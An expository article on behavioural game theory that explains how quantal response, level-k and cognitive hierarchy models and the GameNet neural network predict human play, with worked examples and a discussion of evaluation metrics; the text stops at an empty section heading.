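# Predicting how people play games: models of bounded rationality and deep learning

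## What it means to predict play, and how predictions are tested

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. Its standard method is to look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Most applications also use the equilibrium to predict what people will do, but real players often do something else. Behavioural game theory measures these departures in experiments and tries to predict them, mostly with models of bounded rationality, in which people pursue their own interest but have limited reasoning and make mistakes. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to make these predictions.

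Designers of auctions and security systems want such predictions because, as Leyton-Brown observes in *Modeling Human Play in Games*, the quality of a design depends on how accurately the designer foresees play. D'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) note in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* that builders of AI agents want them too, so that their agents can coordinate with human partners.

### The guessing game

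Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so it makes no sense to name anything higher. A player who expects everyone else to see this has no reason to go above two-thirds of 66.7, which is 44.4. If she also expects the others to expect it of each other, her ceiling drops to 29.6, and so on down. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, follow the argument to its end: when players may name any decimal number, the only equilibrium is for everybody to name zero. (If the rules allow only whole numbers, everybody naming 1 is an equilibrium as well.)

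In August 2015 *The New York Times* asked its readers to play the whole-number version of the game. The statistician Ruobin Gong reports 56,000 entries, though the newspaper's headline, which Leyton-Brown reproduces in his talk, gives 61,140. Gong reports a winning guess of 19, which puts the average at about 28 or 29, so a reader who worked out the equilibrium and guessed zero lost.

Average guesses differ between groups of players, but similar groups miss zero by similar amounts. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 laboratory experiment, the average first guess was 36.73. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) compares this with three newspaper and magazine contests from the late 1990s, where the averages were much lower: 25.47 in the Spanish daily *Expansión*, 22.08 in the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* and 18.91 in the *Financial Times*. Readers had a week or two to think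 and could win much larger prizes. The *Financial Times* also printed a worked example in which 20 won, and Nagel and colleagues suspect that it pulled guesses down. The economist Richard Thaler, who ran that contest in 1997, repeated it in 2015 and got an average of 17.3, as he recounts in Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'*. A new laboratory experiment in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) produced an average of 36.56, within 0.2 of Nagel's figure from three decades earlier.

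The guesses also cluster, with peaks near 33 and 22 in all three newspaper contests. 33 is two-thirds of 50, the right answer for someone who thinks the others guess at random, and 22 is the right answer for someone who thinks the others say 33. Level-k models start from this stepwise reasoning. People miss the equilibrium, but in a regular pattern that a model can use to predict their guesses.

### Games as tables

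Most of the experiments use games small enough to write down as a table. A normal-form game gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions, and the players choose at the same time. Here is one with two actions each, the row player's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the other player will do. Suppose the row player believes that the column player will cooperate with probability $q$. Cooperating then earns $3q$ on average, while defecting earns $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$, which is more for every possible $q$. Cooperating is therefore dominated, meaning that another action earns more whatever the opponent does. In the guessing game, numbers above 66.7 are dominated in a slightly weaker sense,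 since guessing 66.7 never does worse and sometimes does better.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect. A strategy can also assign probabilities to actions. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each action with probability one third. Many games have several equilibria, so the theory alone does not give a single prediction for them.

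### Why experimenters withhold feedback

Nearly all the work on tables concerns one-shot play, also called initial play, in which people play a game once, without feedback or a chance to learn. This restriction helps separate reasoning from learning. As Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) explain in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, even a player with very little insight may drift to the equilibrium after watching enough rounds. They therefore gave each participant 16 different guessing games, with a new partner every time and no results in between. The new partners matter because someone who expects to meet the same opponent again may play to influence the next round.

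Initial play is noisy, since people who have never seen a game played sometimes misread it. Nagel's participants played repeatedly, so researchers treat only their first guesses as initial play. Costa-Gomes and Crawford accept this practice for her groups of 15 to 18, where one person can hardly expect to influence later guesses, but they are less comfortable with it for another experiment's groups of three.

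### Probabilities instead of single choices

People who face the same game will not all choose the same action, and one person might choose differently on another day. A model of play therefore takes a game as input and outputs a probability for each action. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, reject accuracy as a measure of these predictions because it depends only on which action a model ranks first. A forecast of 51% defection and one of 99% would get the same score.

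The task is slightly awkward for standard statistical tools, because the number of probabilities to predict changes with the number of actions in the game. Leyton-Brown tried an obvious one, logistic regression on the raw payoffs, and it predicted worse than giving every action the same probability.

### Moves on a map

Some experiments study sequences of moves instead of a single choice. They usually use a gridworld, a small map of squares on which an agent moves step by step towards objects or goals. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, here each move on each square. A trajectory records the squares the agent visited and the moves it made in one run.

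Value iteration is a standard way to compute the best policy. It starts with a rough value for every square, often zero, and then repeatedly replaces each value with that of the best available move:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for making move $a$ on square $s$, $s'$ is the square it leads to, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points, each move loses 1 point, and $\gamma = 1$. After one sweep, the squares next to the goal have their correct value of 9. After two, the squares behind them have 8, and further sweeps spread the values outwards until they stop changing. The best policy is then to make the move with the highest sum of immediate reward and value of the next square. People and imperfect programs do not always make that move, so the forecast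 is again a distribution, this time over the next move.

### Holding out whole games

A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of results, including its random noise, and then fail on new ones. Researchers usually guard against this by fitting the model on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. Data from games can be split in more than one way. If an experimenter sets aside a random tenth of all the individual decisions, every game in the test portion probably appears in the fitting portion too. A flexible model could then do well by storing how often people chose each action in each game, without capturing anything about why they chose it.

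Wright and Leyton-Brown split their data this way in an early version of their work, but later split it by game, so that all the decisions from one game fall on the same side. They divide the games at random into ten parts, fit each model on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. They do this ten times with new random divisions and average the results, so that the score depends less on any one division. Statisticians also have formulas that penalise a model for each extra parameter instead of testing it on held-out data, but the guarantees for these formulas hold only as the amount of data goes to infinity.

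A good score on held-out games shows that a model can predict how people from the same experiments play new games. The same person may have played games in both the training and test data. How much worse the model does with people from outside those experiments, called its transfer error, has to be measured separately.

### Two ways to keep score

Suppose ten people play the game in the table above, and six defect. The traditional score is the likelihood, the probability that a model gave to the choices people actually made. Researchers take its logarithm, because the product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to handle comfortably, and often flip the sign so that lower is better:

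$$\text{negative log-likelihood} = -\sum_a n_a \log f_a$$

where $f_a$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ and $n_a$ is the number of people who chose it. The main alternative is squared error, the sum over actions of the squared gap between the predicted probability and the observed share $\bar p_a$:

$$\text{squared error} = \sum_a (f_a - \bar p_a)^2$$

With logarithms to base 10, five possible forecasts score as follows.

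| Predicted chance of defecting | Negative log-likelihood | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random guessing) | 3.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 (exactly right) | 2.92 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 3.38 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 8.03 | 0.30 |
| 1.00 (Nash equilibrium) | infinite | 0.32 |

Both scores rank the forecasts the same way here. But the last step, from 0.99 to 1, hardly changes the squared error and makes the other score infinite, because four people did something the forecast had given zero probability. This happens often. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled 142 games from ten studies, and in 82% of the games every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to something that at least one person did. To score the equilibrium at all, they had to mix in some random play and fit the amount as an extra parameter.

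D'Eon and colleagues, including Wright and Leyton-Brown, later argued for squared error. The standard argument for likelihood assumes that one of the competing models is true. Models with a few interpretable parameters are almost never true, so a score has to rank forecasts that are all somewhat wrong. They start with a minimal requirement that one forecast should score better than another if it is at least as close to the truth for every action and closer for at least one. This should hold both on the observed data and on average over new samples.

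Log-based scores can fail even that. In one of their examples, 100 people choose among three actions and split 1, 19 and 80. The forecast (0, 0.2, 0.8) is nearly perfect, and the forecast (0, 1, 0) is far off. Both give zero probability to the action that one person took, so both score infinity. Their squared errors are 0.0002 and about 1.3.

They also want the score itself to show how accurate a forecast is. If 12 of 20 people defect instead of 6 of 10, a forecast of 0.60 still fits exactly, but its negative log-likelihood doubles from 2.9 to 5.8. Dividing by the number of people (which gives cross-entropy) removes the doubling, but the exact forecast then scores 0.29, and a reader can't tell from that score that the forecast has no room for improvement. When nine of ten people defect, the same forecast is well off, yet its cross-entropy improves to 0.24. Squared error rises from 0 to 0.18,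 as it should. Simple error rate does worst of all. When six of ten people defect, it is 0.48 for the exact forecast and 0.40 for the forecast that everyone defects, so it favors an exaggerated forecast over an exact one.

Squared error is not the only score that meets all their demands. They identify a whole family, which they call diagonal bounded Bregman divergences. Each member starts from a convex function $b$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and measures, action by action, how far $b$ at the observed share lies above the tangent line drawn at the forecast:

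$$L = \sum_a \left[ b(\bar p_a) - b(f_a) - b'(f_a)(\bar p_a - f_a) \right]$$

Setting $b(x) = x^2$ gives squared error, the only commonly used score in the family. Setting $b(x) = x \log x$ gives a log-based score, but the family excludes it because $b$ must have a bounded slope. The slope of $x \log x$ goes to minus infinity at zero, which causes the infinite penalties.

The choice of score matters on real data too. D'Eon and colleagues scored Nash equilibrium and two models of bounded rationality on the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each claim a sum, both receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant pays a penalty to the lower. When the penalty was high, Nash equilibrium ranked first of the three by error rate, second by squared error and last by every log-based score. In that version, 76% of participants made the equilibrium claim, compared with 8% when the penalty was low.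 The log-based scores for equilibrium were infinite in both versions.

The argument has limits, most of which its proponents state themselves. It applies only when the data include several people's choices in each game. The demand that a perfect forecast score exactly zero is partly a matter of taste. For a large neural network that can represent nearly any distribution, it is enough that the true distribution gets the best expected score, and log-likelihood meets that requirement. The proponents object to log-based scores only for reporting how good a model is, not for training it. One could also argue that a model deserves a severe penalty for giving zero probability to an action that people then take, though an infinite penalty makes a nearly correct model indistinguishable from a useless one. Much of the literature reports likelihoods anyway. Those figures grow with the number of participants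 and depend on how many actions each game has, so they can rank models on one dataset but can't be compared across datasets.

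## Quantal response, level-k and cognitive hierarchy, compared on pooled experiments

Nash equilibrium assumes that players choose the best action given their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. Each classical model of bounded rationality relaxes at least one of these assumptions. In quantal response equilibrium, players know how others behave but choose noisily. In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, players respond to mistaken beliefs, because each player assumes the others are less sophisticated. Quantal cognitive hierarchy (QCH) includes both noisy choice and mistaken beliefs, and with only two parameters it predicts better than any of the older models.

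### A game with three actions

The models are easiest to compare on a single game. Two players choose at the same time from T, M and B. Both face the same table, which gives a player's own payoff in cents:

| | Opponent plays T | Opponent plays M | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 10 | 3 | 18 |
| **M** | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| **B** | 8 | 25 | 15 |

B dominates M because it earns more in every column. If nobody plays M, T earns more than B against both remaining actions. The only equilibrium is therefore for both players to choose T and earn 10 each. They would earn 20 each if both chose M, but either could then gain by switching to B.

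T is a good choice only if the opponent rarely plays M. T earns 2 more than B if the opponent plays T and 3 more if the opponent plays B, but 22 less if the opponent plays M. B becomes the better choice once the chance of M passes a threshold between 8% and 12%, depending on how the opponent divides the rest between T and B. So a model's forecast for this game depends heavily on how many people it predicts will play a dominated action.

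### Noisy choice with correct beliefs

Quantal response builds on the idea that people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Leyton-Brown illustrates it with three actions worth $1.01, $1 and $0.25. A player who best responds always takes the $1.01. A player who responds quantally takes the first two about equally often and the last one rarely. The usual formula, called logit, gives action $a$ the probability

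$$s(a) = \frac{\exp[\lambda\, u(a)]}{\sum_{a'} \exp[\lambda\, u(a')]}$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and $\lambda$ is the precision. Zero precision gives random choice, and as precision grows the formula approaches best response. (Gridworld researchers apply the same formula to sequences of moves, and call the result Boltzmann rationality.)

Suppose a player of the three-action game expects the opponent to choose at random. T then earns 10.33 on average, M 8.33 and B 16. With a precision of 0.2, the exponentials of precision times average payoff are about 7.9, 5.3 and 24.5. Dividing each by their sum gives choice probabilities of 20.9% for T, 14.0% for M and 65.0% for B.

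McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned this rule into an equilibrium. Every player responds quantally to the others' actual behaviour, including its noise:

$$s_i^* = \mathrm{QBR}_i(s_{-i}^*; \lambda) \quad \text{for every player } i$$

Here QBR is the quantal response above, and $s_{-i}^*$ is the behaviour of everyone except $i$. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists. They also showed that in the logit version, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes. In nearly all games, this limit selects a single Nash equilibrium, even when the game has several.

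We can find the equilibrium in the three-action game by starting from random play and repeatedly computing the quantal response to the previous result until the numbers stop changing. At a precision of 0.2, the equilibrium is 48.2% for T, 8.1% for M and 43.7% for B. T is slightly ahead of B, but more than half the players still depart from the Nash prediction.

### A fixed number of steps

Level-k models grew out of the stepwise reasoning in Nagel's guessing games and a 1994 study by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson. A level-0 player, in nearly all versions, chooses at random. A level-1 player best responds to level-0, a level-2 player best responds to level-1, and so on:

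$$\pi_0(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}, \qquad \pi_k = \mathrm{BR}(\pi_{k-1})$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and BR is the best response. The forecast for a population is the average of the levels' choices, weighted by how many players are at each level.

In the three-action game, a level-1 player picks B, because B earns the most against random play. A level-2 player expects B and picks T, which earns 18. Every higher level also picks T, so two steps of reasoning are enough to reach the equilibrium.

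Real players are less consistent than this, so the version that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested adds errors. It has levels 0, 1 and 2, and a player above level 0 departs from the best response with a fixed probability $\epsilon_k$. When this happens, the player is equally likely to choose any of the other actions, regardless of its payoff. Higher-level players do not expect these errors, so a level-2 player still believes that level-1 players always pick B.

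In Stahl and Wilson's model, which Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k, players respond quantally and know that the level below does too. With a precision of 0.2, level-1 plays M 14.0% of the time, which is above the threshold. Against that behaviour, B earns 14.94 on average and T only 14.22, so level-2 plays T 43.9% of the time, M 5.5% and B 50.6%. Noise at level 1 has changed which action is best at level 2, as well as spreading the predicted play across the actions. If level-1's precision is above about 0.24, level-1 plays M rarely enough for T to be the best choice again.

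### Beliefs about all the lower levels

A level-2 player in these models overlooks the possibility that some opponents are level-0. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed instead that a player at level $m$ knows the relative numbers of all the lower levels and best responds to the mixture. In their main version the levels follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts with only one parameter, the mean $\tau$:

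$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}, \qquad \pi_m = \mathrm{BR}\!\left(\frac{\sum_{k<m} f(k)\,\pi_k}{\sum_{k<m} f(k)}\right)$$

Players are still overconfident, since nobody imagines an opponent at their own level or above. Players above level-0 also make no errors in choosing their best response, so all the noise in the forecast comes from level-0 players.

Camerer and colleagues reported that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits data from many games. With $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player in the three-action game believes that 40% of opponents are level-0 and 60% are level-1. Level-0 players choose M a third of the time, so the level-2 player expects M with probability 13.3% and picks B. A level-3 player expects M with probability 9.2% and picks T. A player therefore needs one more step of reasoning to choose T in the cognitive hierarchy model than in level-k.

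QCH replaces the best response in this formula with a quantal response at a single precision. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Beyond Equilibrium*, defined it with levels 0 to 4 and a free share for each. Poisson-QCH, which they later recommended, uses the Poisson distribution and so has only two parameters, $\tau$ and $\lambda$. (It is identical to a model that Camerer published with Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey in 2016.)

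The table lists the forecasts for the three-action game. The last row uses the parameter values that Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted to their pooled data.

| Model | T | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 48.2% | 8.1% | 43.7% |
| Level-1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Level-2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantal level-1, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 20.9% | 14.0% | 65.0% |
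| Quantal level-2, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 43.9% | 5.5% | 50.6% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, $\tau = 1.5$ | 26.6% | 7.4% | 66.0% |
| Poisson-QCH, $\tau = 1.12$, $\lambda = 0.20$ | 28.8% | 18.7% | 52.5% |

### Testing the models on the same data

Until 2010 nobody had compared the main models' predictions on the same data. Wright and Leyton-Brown checked all 1,698 citations of the papers that introduced these models and found only 20 relevant studies. Most of these compared a single model with Nash equilibrium, and few tested any model on data that had not been used to fit it. So they compared the models on data pooled from six published experiments, with 75 games and 6,974 decisions. Quantal level-k predicted best on the pooled data and on four of the six experiments.

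Their later and larger study, whose journal version appeared in 2017, used 13,863 decisions from ten experiments. Each experiment contributed between 400 and 2,992 decisions. All 142 games had two players, and 108 of them had exactly three actions per player. Unlike the 2010 study, this one held out whole games. It also added a fifth model, noisy introspection, in which a player reasons about what others think of what others think, with more noise at each step.

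Quantal level-k again predicted best on the pooled data, and on most of the individual experiments no model did significantly better. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy performed about equally well, which suggests that their different assumptions about players' beliefs matter little when the model lacks a good account of errors. Quantal response equilibrium beat them on some experiments and lost to them on others. Wright and Leyton-Brown take this as evidence that people make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them, and that people's limited reasoning is a separate fact. The success of quantal level-k, which includes both, supports this interpretation.

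Nash equilibrium predicted play poorly even when mixed with random play. The best-fitting mixture was well over half random. Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model in all but two of the experiments. The participants in one of those two were an unusual group, fourth- and fifth-year students of finance and accounting.

Wright and Leyton-Brown then tested variations of the best-performing model, Stahl and Wilson's. That model has five parameters and allows level-2 players to be wrong about how noisy level-1 players are. The variations changed this feature and three others: the highest level, whether all levels share one precision, and whether players respond to one lower level or to all of them. The scores below are exponents of ten, so a score of 110 means that the model gave the held-out data a probability $10^{110}$ times as high as random guessing did.

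| Model | Parameters | Score on pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal level-k, levels 0 and 1 only | 2 | 87.4 |
| Quantal level-k, Poisson levels, accurate beliefs about noise | 2 | 106.9 |
| Quantal level-k as Stahl and Wilson proposed it | 5 | 108.7 |
| QCH, levels 0 to 3 | 4 | 110.4 |
| Poisson-QCH | 2 | 110.5 |
| Quantal level-k, levels 0 to 3, free beliefs about noise | 7 | 113.5 |

The two Poisson models differ only in what players believe about others, and having players respond to all the lower levels improves the score from 106.9 to 110.5. So the choice between level-k and cognitive hierarchy beliefs does matter when the model includes errors. The seven-parameter model scores highest, but its results vary much more from one division of the data to another, so Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend Poisson-QCH.

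These ratios are so large because they multiply over many decisions. If the score refers to one test part of about 1,386 decisions, as its definition implies, then $10^{110}$ is a factor of about 1.2 per decision. In a game with three actions, random guessing gives the action a person took a probability of 33%, and Poisson-QCH gives it about 40% on (geometric) average. Poisson cognitive hierarchy, with a score of about 90, gives it 39%. Much of the remaining gap to 100% is probably variation among people that no model could predict, but we can't tell how much from the likelihoods alone.

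Testing on held-out games also changed the models' ranking, which matched the training ranking only 45% of the time. One variant ranked fifth on the training data but fourteenth on new games, so a study that reported only training fit would have overrated it.

### What the fitted parameters showed

Wright and Leyton-Brown then computed a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible parameter setting given the data. For Poisson cognitive hierarchy, it put more than 99% of the probability on an average between 0.70 and 0.76 steps. That is about half the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues had suggested as a rough guess and later papers often cited as a finding. Only the smallest of the ten experiments supported a value near 1.5.

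In the three-action game the difference is large. When players reason an average of 0.73 steps, 48% of them are level-0. Players at every higher level put the chance of M at 16% or more, so they all pick B.

Another oddity in the quantal level-k fit was that level-1 players had a precision of 0.16, but level-2 players behaved as if it were only 0.05. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that the low figure compensated for the model's leaving level-0 players out of level-2 players' beliefs, though people may well also find it hard to predict others while working out their own choice. In the three-action game, a level-1 player with a precision of 0.16 picks B 59% of the time, but a level-2 player who assumes a precision of 0.05 expects only 41%. Mixing level-0 and level-1 players in their fitted proportions gives 48%, so the wrong belief about noise lowers the prediction much as a correct belief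 about the mixture would. QCH includes the mixture directly, and it predicts better with fewer parameters.

All these models put many people at level 0. The estimated share was 32% in quantal level-k and 33% in Poisson-QCH. Quantal level-k put another 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Economists usually assume that very few people are level-0 players, and that level 0 is mainly something higher-level players imagine about their opponents. The high estimates could mean that many people act without thinking about their opponents, or that a third of the data does not fit the rest of the model and gets classified as random play.

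### What level-0 players do

Choosing at random is an odd description of anyone, however unsophisticated. It gives a dominated action that pays everyone badly the same chance as an action that pays everyone well. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, replaced it with simple rules that a person could follow without forming a belief about the opponent. They call such behaviour non-strategic, and stress that it need not be thoughtless. They considered six rules, here applied to the three-action game:

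| Heuristic | Which actions it recommends | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | Those that can earn the highest payoff | B (25) |
| Maxmin | Those with the best worst case | B (8) |
| Minimax regret | Those with the smallest worst-case regret | B (3) |
| Fairness | Those that can lead to the most equal payoffs | T, M and B |
| Welfare | Those that can lead to the highest total payoff | M (40) |
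| Max symmetric | Those that earn most if both players choose alike | M (20) |

Regret is the payoff a player loses by not choosing the best response to the opponent's action. The maximum regret is 22 for T (if the opponent plays M), 18 for M and 3 for B. The last two rows suggest why somemight play the dominated action, M, because a person looking for the best outcome for both players will notice that each gets 20 if both play M.

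To combine the rules, each one gets a weight $w_f$, and random choice gets what is left, $w_0$:

$$\pi_0(a) = \frac{w_0 + \sum_f w_f f(a)}{\sum_{a'} \left[ w_0 + \sum_f w_f f(a') \right]}$$

where $f(a)$ is 1 if the rule recommends only that action and 0 if it does not recommend it. When a rule recommends several actions, they share the 1 between them. A rule that recommends every action counts as zero, on the assumption that people ignore considerations that do not help them choose. Fairness drops out of the example for this reason, as it does in every symmetric game, since matching choices always give equal payoffs.

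With illustrative weights of 0.4 for random choice, 0.3 for fairness, 0.2 for maxmax and 0.05 each for maxmin and max symmetric, T scores 0.40, M 0.45 and B 0.65. Dividing each score by the total of 1.5, a level-0 player chooses T 27% of the time, M 30% and B 43%.

Wright and Leyton-Brown tried every subset of the six rules inside Poisson-QCH. The best subset contained maxmax, maxmin, fairness and max symmetric. Adding regret or welfare improved the fit to the training data but worsened predictions on held-out games, a sign of overfitting. Fairness had the largest weight, followed by maxmax, but max symmetric was the most useful rule on its own, presumably because fairness was uninformative in the 91 symmetric games in the data.

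Wright and Leyton-Brown also tried graded versions of the rules, which score every action by degree, so that an action with a slightly lower maximum payoff still gets most of the score. An automated search tested 1,766 combinations of rules and settings. The best ones mixed yes-or-no rules with graded ones, which prompted Wright and Leyton-Brown to add graded versions of the four chosen rules. The resulting eight-rule model did at least as well as any model the search had found.

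The new level-0 models greatly improved predictions for held-out games. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy gained even more than Poisson-QCH, although the level-0 rules had been selected to suit Poisson-QCH. The three models also performed much more alike with a good account of level-0, so some of the earlier differences between them came from how well each could compensate for an unrealistic level-0 model.

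The estimated share of level-0 players also rose, from 32% with random choice to 37% with the four rules and 58% with all eight. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that non-strategic behaviour is common even in strategic settings. The estimate also depends heavily on how level-0 play is defined. All three fits used the same participants and choices, so the extra 26 percentage points are people whom the model with random level-0 choice would have classified as reasoning about their opponents. The share measures how much of the data the level-0 rules can account for, and it would be risky to read it as a count of people who do not think about others.

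### Objections to the models

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any single game if every action has some chance of being played and the modeller can choose how errors are distributed. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

Suppose that 80% of people play the dominated action M in the three-action game, and 10% each play T and B. Against that population, T earns 5.2, M 16.5 and B 22.3. Suppose also that players misjudge M's payoff by +30 with probability 80% and by −120 with probability 20%, and T's payoff by +18 or −18 with equal probability. Both errors average zero. M looks best whenever its error is positive, which is 80% of the time. Otherwise, T and B each look best half the time. These choices reproduce the original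 80/10/10 split exactly, so it counts as a quantal response equilibrium.

The logit formula does not allow this, because it requires errors to have the same distribution for every action. A better action therefore always gets a higher probability, and M can never be more common than B. Haile and colleagues accept that this can be a strong restriction, especially in games with more than two actions. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* derives strong restrictions from four general axioms about noisy choice, without assuming the logit formula. Wright and Leyton-Brown's test is also harder to pass than a fit to one game, because a single precision has to work for games that were not used to choose it. The proof is a good reason to distrust a close fit to a single game, but it does not undermine Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison.

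The parameters may not be stable across games. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2012) had the same people play two families of games. In one family, people who seemed to reason more deeply than others in one game did not reliably do so in another. Measures of strategic intelligence were also mostly unrelated to people's levels. They conclude that level-k is one of several heuristics that some situations trigger and others do not. A population forecast can still work when individuals change levels, because it needs only the overall mix to stay the same. But the mix seems to change too. In the four games with more than five actions, the estimated average for Poisson cognitive hierarchy fell to 0.22 steps. Wright and Leyton-Brown advise refitting the parameters for each application and acknowledge that the depth of people's reasoning may depend on the game.

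Another problem with precision is that it depends on the units of payment. If the payoffs in the three-action game were ten times larger, a level-1 player with a precision of 0.2 would pick B almost every time instead of 65% of the time. It is unclear whether real people react this way. In the 2010 study, quantal response equilibrium predicted most individual experiments better from the raw numbers participants saw than from the money those numbers were worth. Converting everything to cents worked very poorly on the pooled data. The 2017 study still converted to cents to put the experiments on a common scale, so its precision of 0.20 may not carry over to games with much larger stakes.

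A model can also predict choices well without describing how people arrive at them. Experiments that observe reasoning more directly give the step-by-step models some support. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski (2014) had teams of two play a guessing game, and each member could send their teammate a single message arguing for a number. From these messages, the researchers classified between 20% and 42% of players as level-0. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates from choices alone fall within that range, at least for the simpler level-0 models. Higher-level players' beliefs about level-0 play were also close to what level-0 players actually proposed.

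Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, asked one group of participants to predict how another group had played. The predictors often expected a few naive players and others who best respond to them, the kind of mixture that cognitive hierarchy assumes. Neither experiment shows that people calculate anything like a Poisson-weighted average. Wright and Leyton-Brown believe that step-by-step reasoning is a real mental process, but they are less sure about quantal response, which may just approximate error better than uniform noise does.

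The freedom to choose level-0 is harder to defend. Every higher level builds on it, so a researcher who picks it after seeing the data can explain many different results. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) explained choices in hide-and-seek well with a model in which level-0 players favour locations that stand out, but they used those same choices to estimate how much each location stood out. Wolff (2017) measured this separately in four experiments, and the model did not explain people's choices with any of the four measures. A modified version fitted hide-and-seek but failed on a related game in which players try not to match.

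Wright and Leyton-Brown's heuristics are less open to this objection, because the researchers applied the same rules and weights to every game and judged them on held-out games. However, the rules use only payoffs, so they cannot explain why people favour one box over another when the boxes differ only in their labels. The six candidate rules also came from earlier studies and the researchers' own introspection, and Leyton-Brown has pointed out that it is hard to know whether they included the right ones or combined them correctly. His next project with Wright and Jason Hartford, GameNet, was a neural network that learns its own features from the payoff table.

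## GameNet: a neural network that reads payoff tables

Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced GameNet in 2016, in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*. GameNet predicted play in held-out games better than QCH, even when QCH had the hand-written level-0 rules. Surprisingly, the network did best with no step-by-step reasoning.

### Why an ordinary network does badly

A feed-forward network, the simplest kind of neural network, turns one fixed-length list of numbers into another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. For a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the network takes both players' payoffs as a list of $2mn$ numbers and returns $m$ probabilities, one for each row. A three-by-three game needs 18 inputs and 3 outputs, and a network built for it can't take a game with four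 actions.

The order of the list causes another problem. If an experimenter swaps the top and bottom rows of a game, the players face the same decision, but the payoffs go to different inputs with different weights, so the network treats the result as a new game. A three-by-three game has 36 such versions (six orders of the rows times six of the columns). Leyton-Brown and Wright point out in the lecture slides *Machine Learning for Behavioral Game Theory* that the network might even have to learn what dominance is separately for each pair of actions.

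Hartford and colleagues tried feed-forward networks on games of a single size and found that the networks often overfitted. They then randomly shuffled the rows and columns of the payoff tables before every pass through the training data, much as image researchers rotate and shift images. Predictions for new games improved greatly, which meant that much of the overfitting had come from the order of the rows and columns. The network still worked for only one size of game.

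A referee for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (2016), thought these shuffled networks did well enough to raise doubts about the need for a new architecture. The referee suggested padding small games with copies of their last row and column until all games were the same size. That would handle small games, but it would still require fixing a maximum size in advance. Copying a row also adds an action to the game, which the network would have to learn to ignore.

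### Building the symmetry into the network

GameNet does not have to learn from examples that order is irrelevant, because its structure guarantees it. If someone reorders the rows of a game, the predicted probabilities move with the rows. If someone reorders the columns, the prediction for the row player stays the same. The technical name for this property is permutation equivariance. In symbols,

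$$f(PU^{(r)}Q,\; PU^{(c)}Q) = P\,f(U^{(r)}, U^{(c)})$$

where $U^{(r)}$ and $U^{(c)}$ are the payoff tables of the row and column players, $f$ is the network's forecast for the row player, and $P$ and $Q$ are any reorderings of the rows and columns.

Convolutional networks use a similar idea to recognise images. They apply the same small filter at every position, so an object produces the same features wherever it appears. Those filters usually cover a patch of neighbouring pixels, but GameNet's filters cover a single cell because neighbouring rows of a payoff table have no special connection.

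This symmetry assumes that an action's name and position don't affect how people play. Another referee objected that the paper gave no evidence that players treat all actions alike, and expected evidence to the contrary even in the prisoner's dilemma. The assumption is weaker than that objection suggests, because GameNet can still treat cooperating and defecting differently based on their payoffs. But since it ignores names and positions, GameNet, like the hand-written level-0 rules, cannot explain why people favour some boxes in hide-and-seek. Hartford and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the effects of ordering.

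### From payoffs to features

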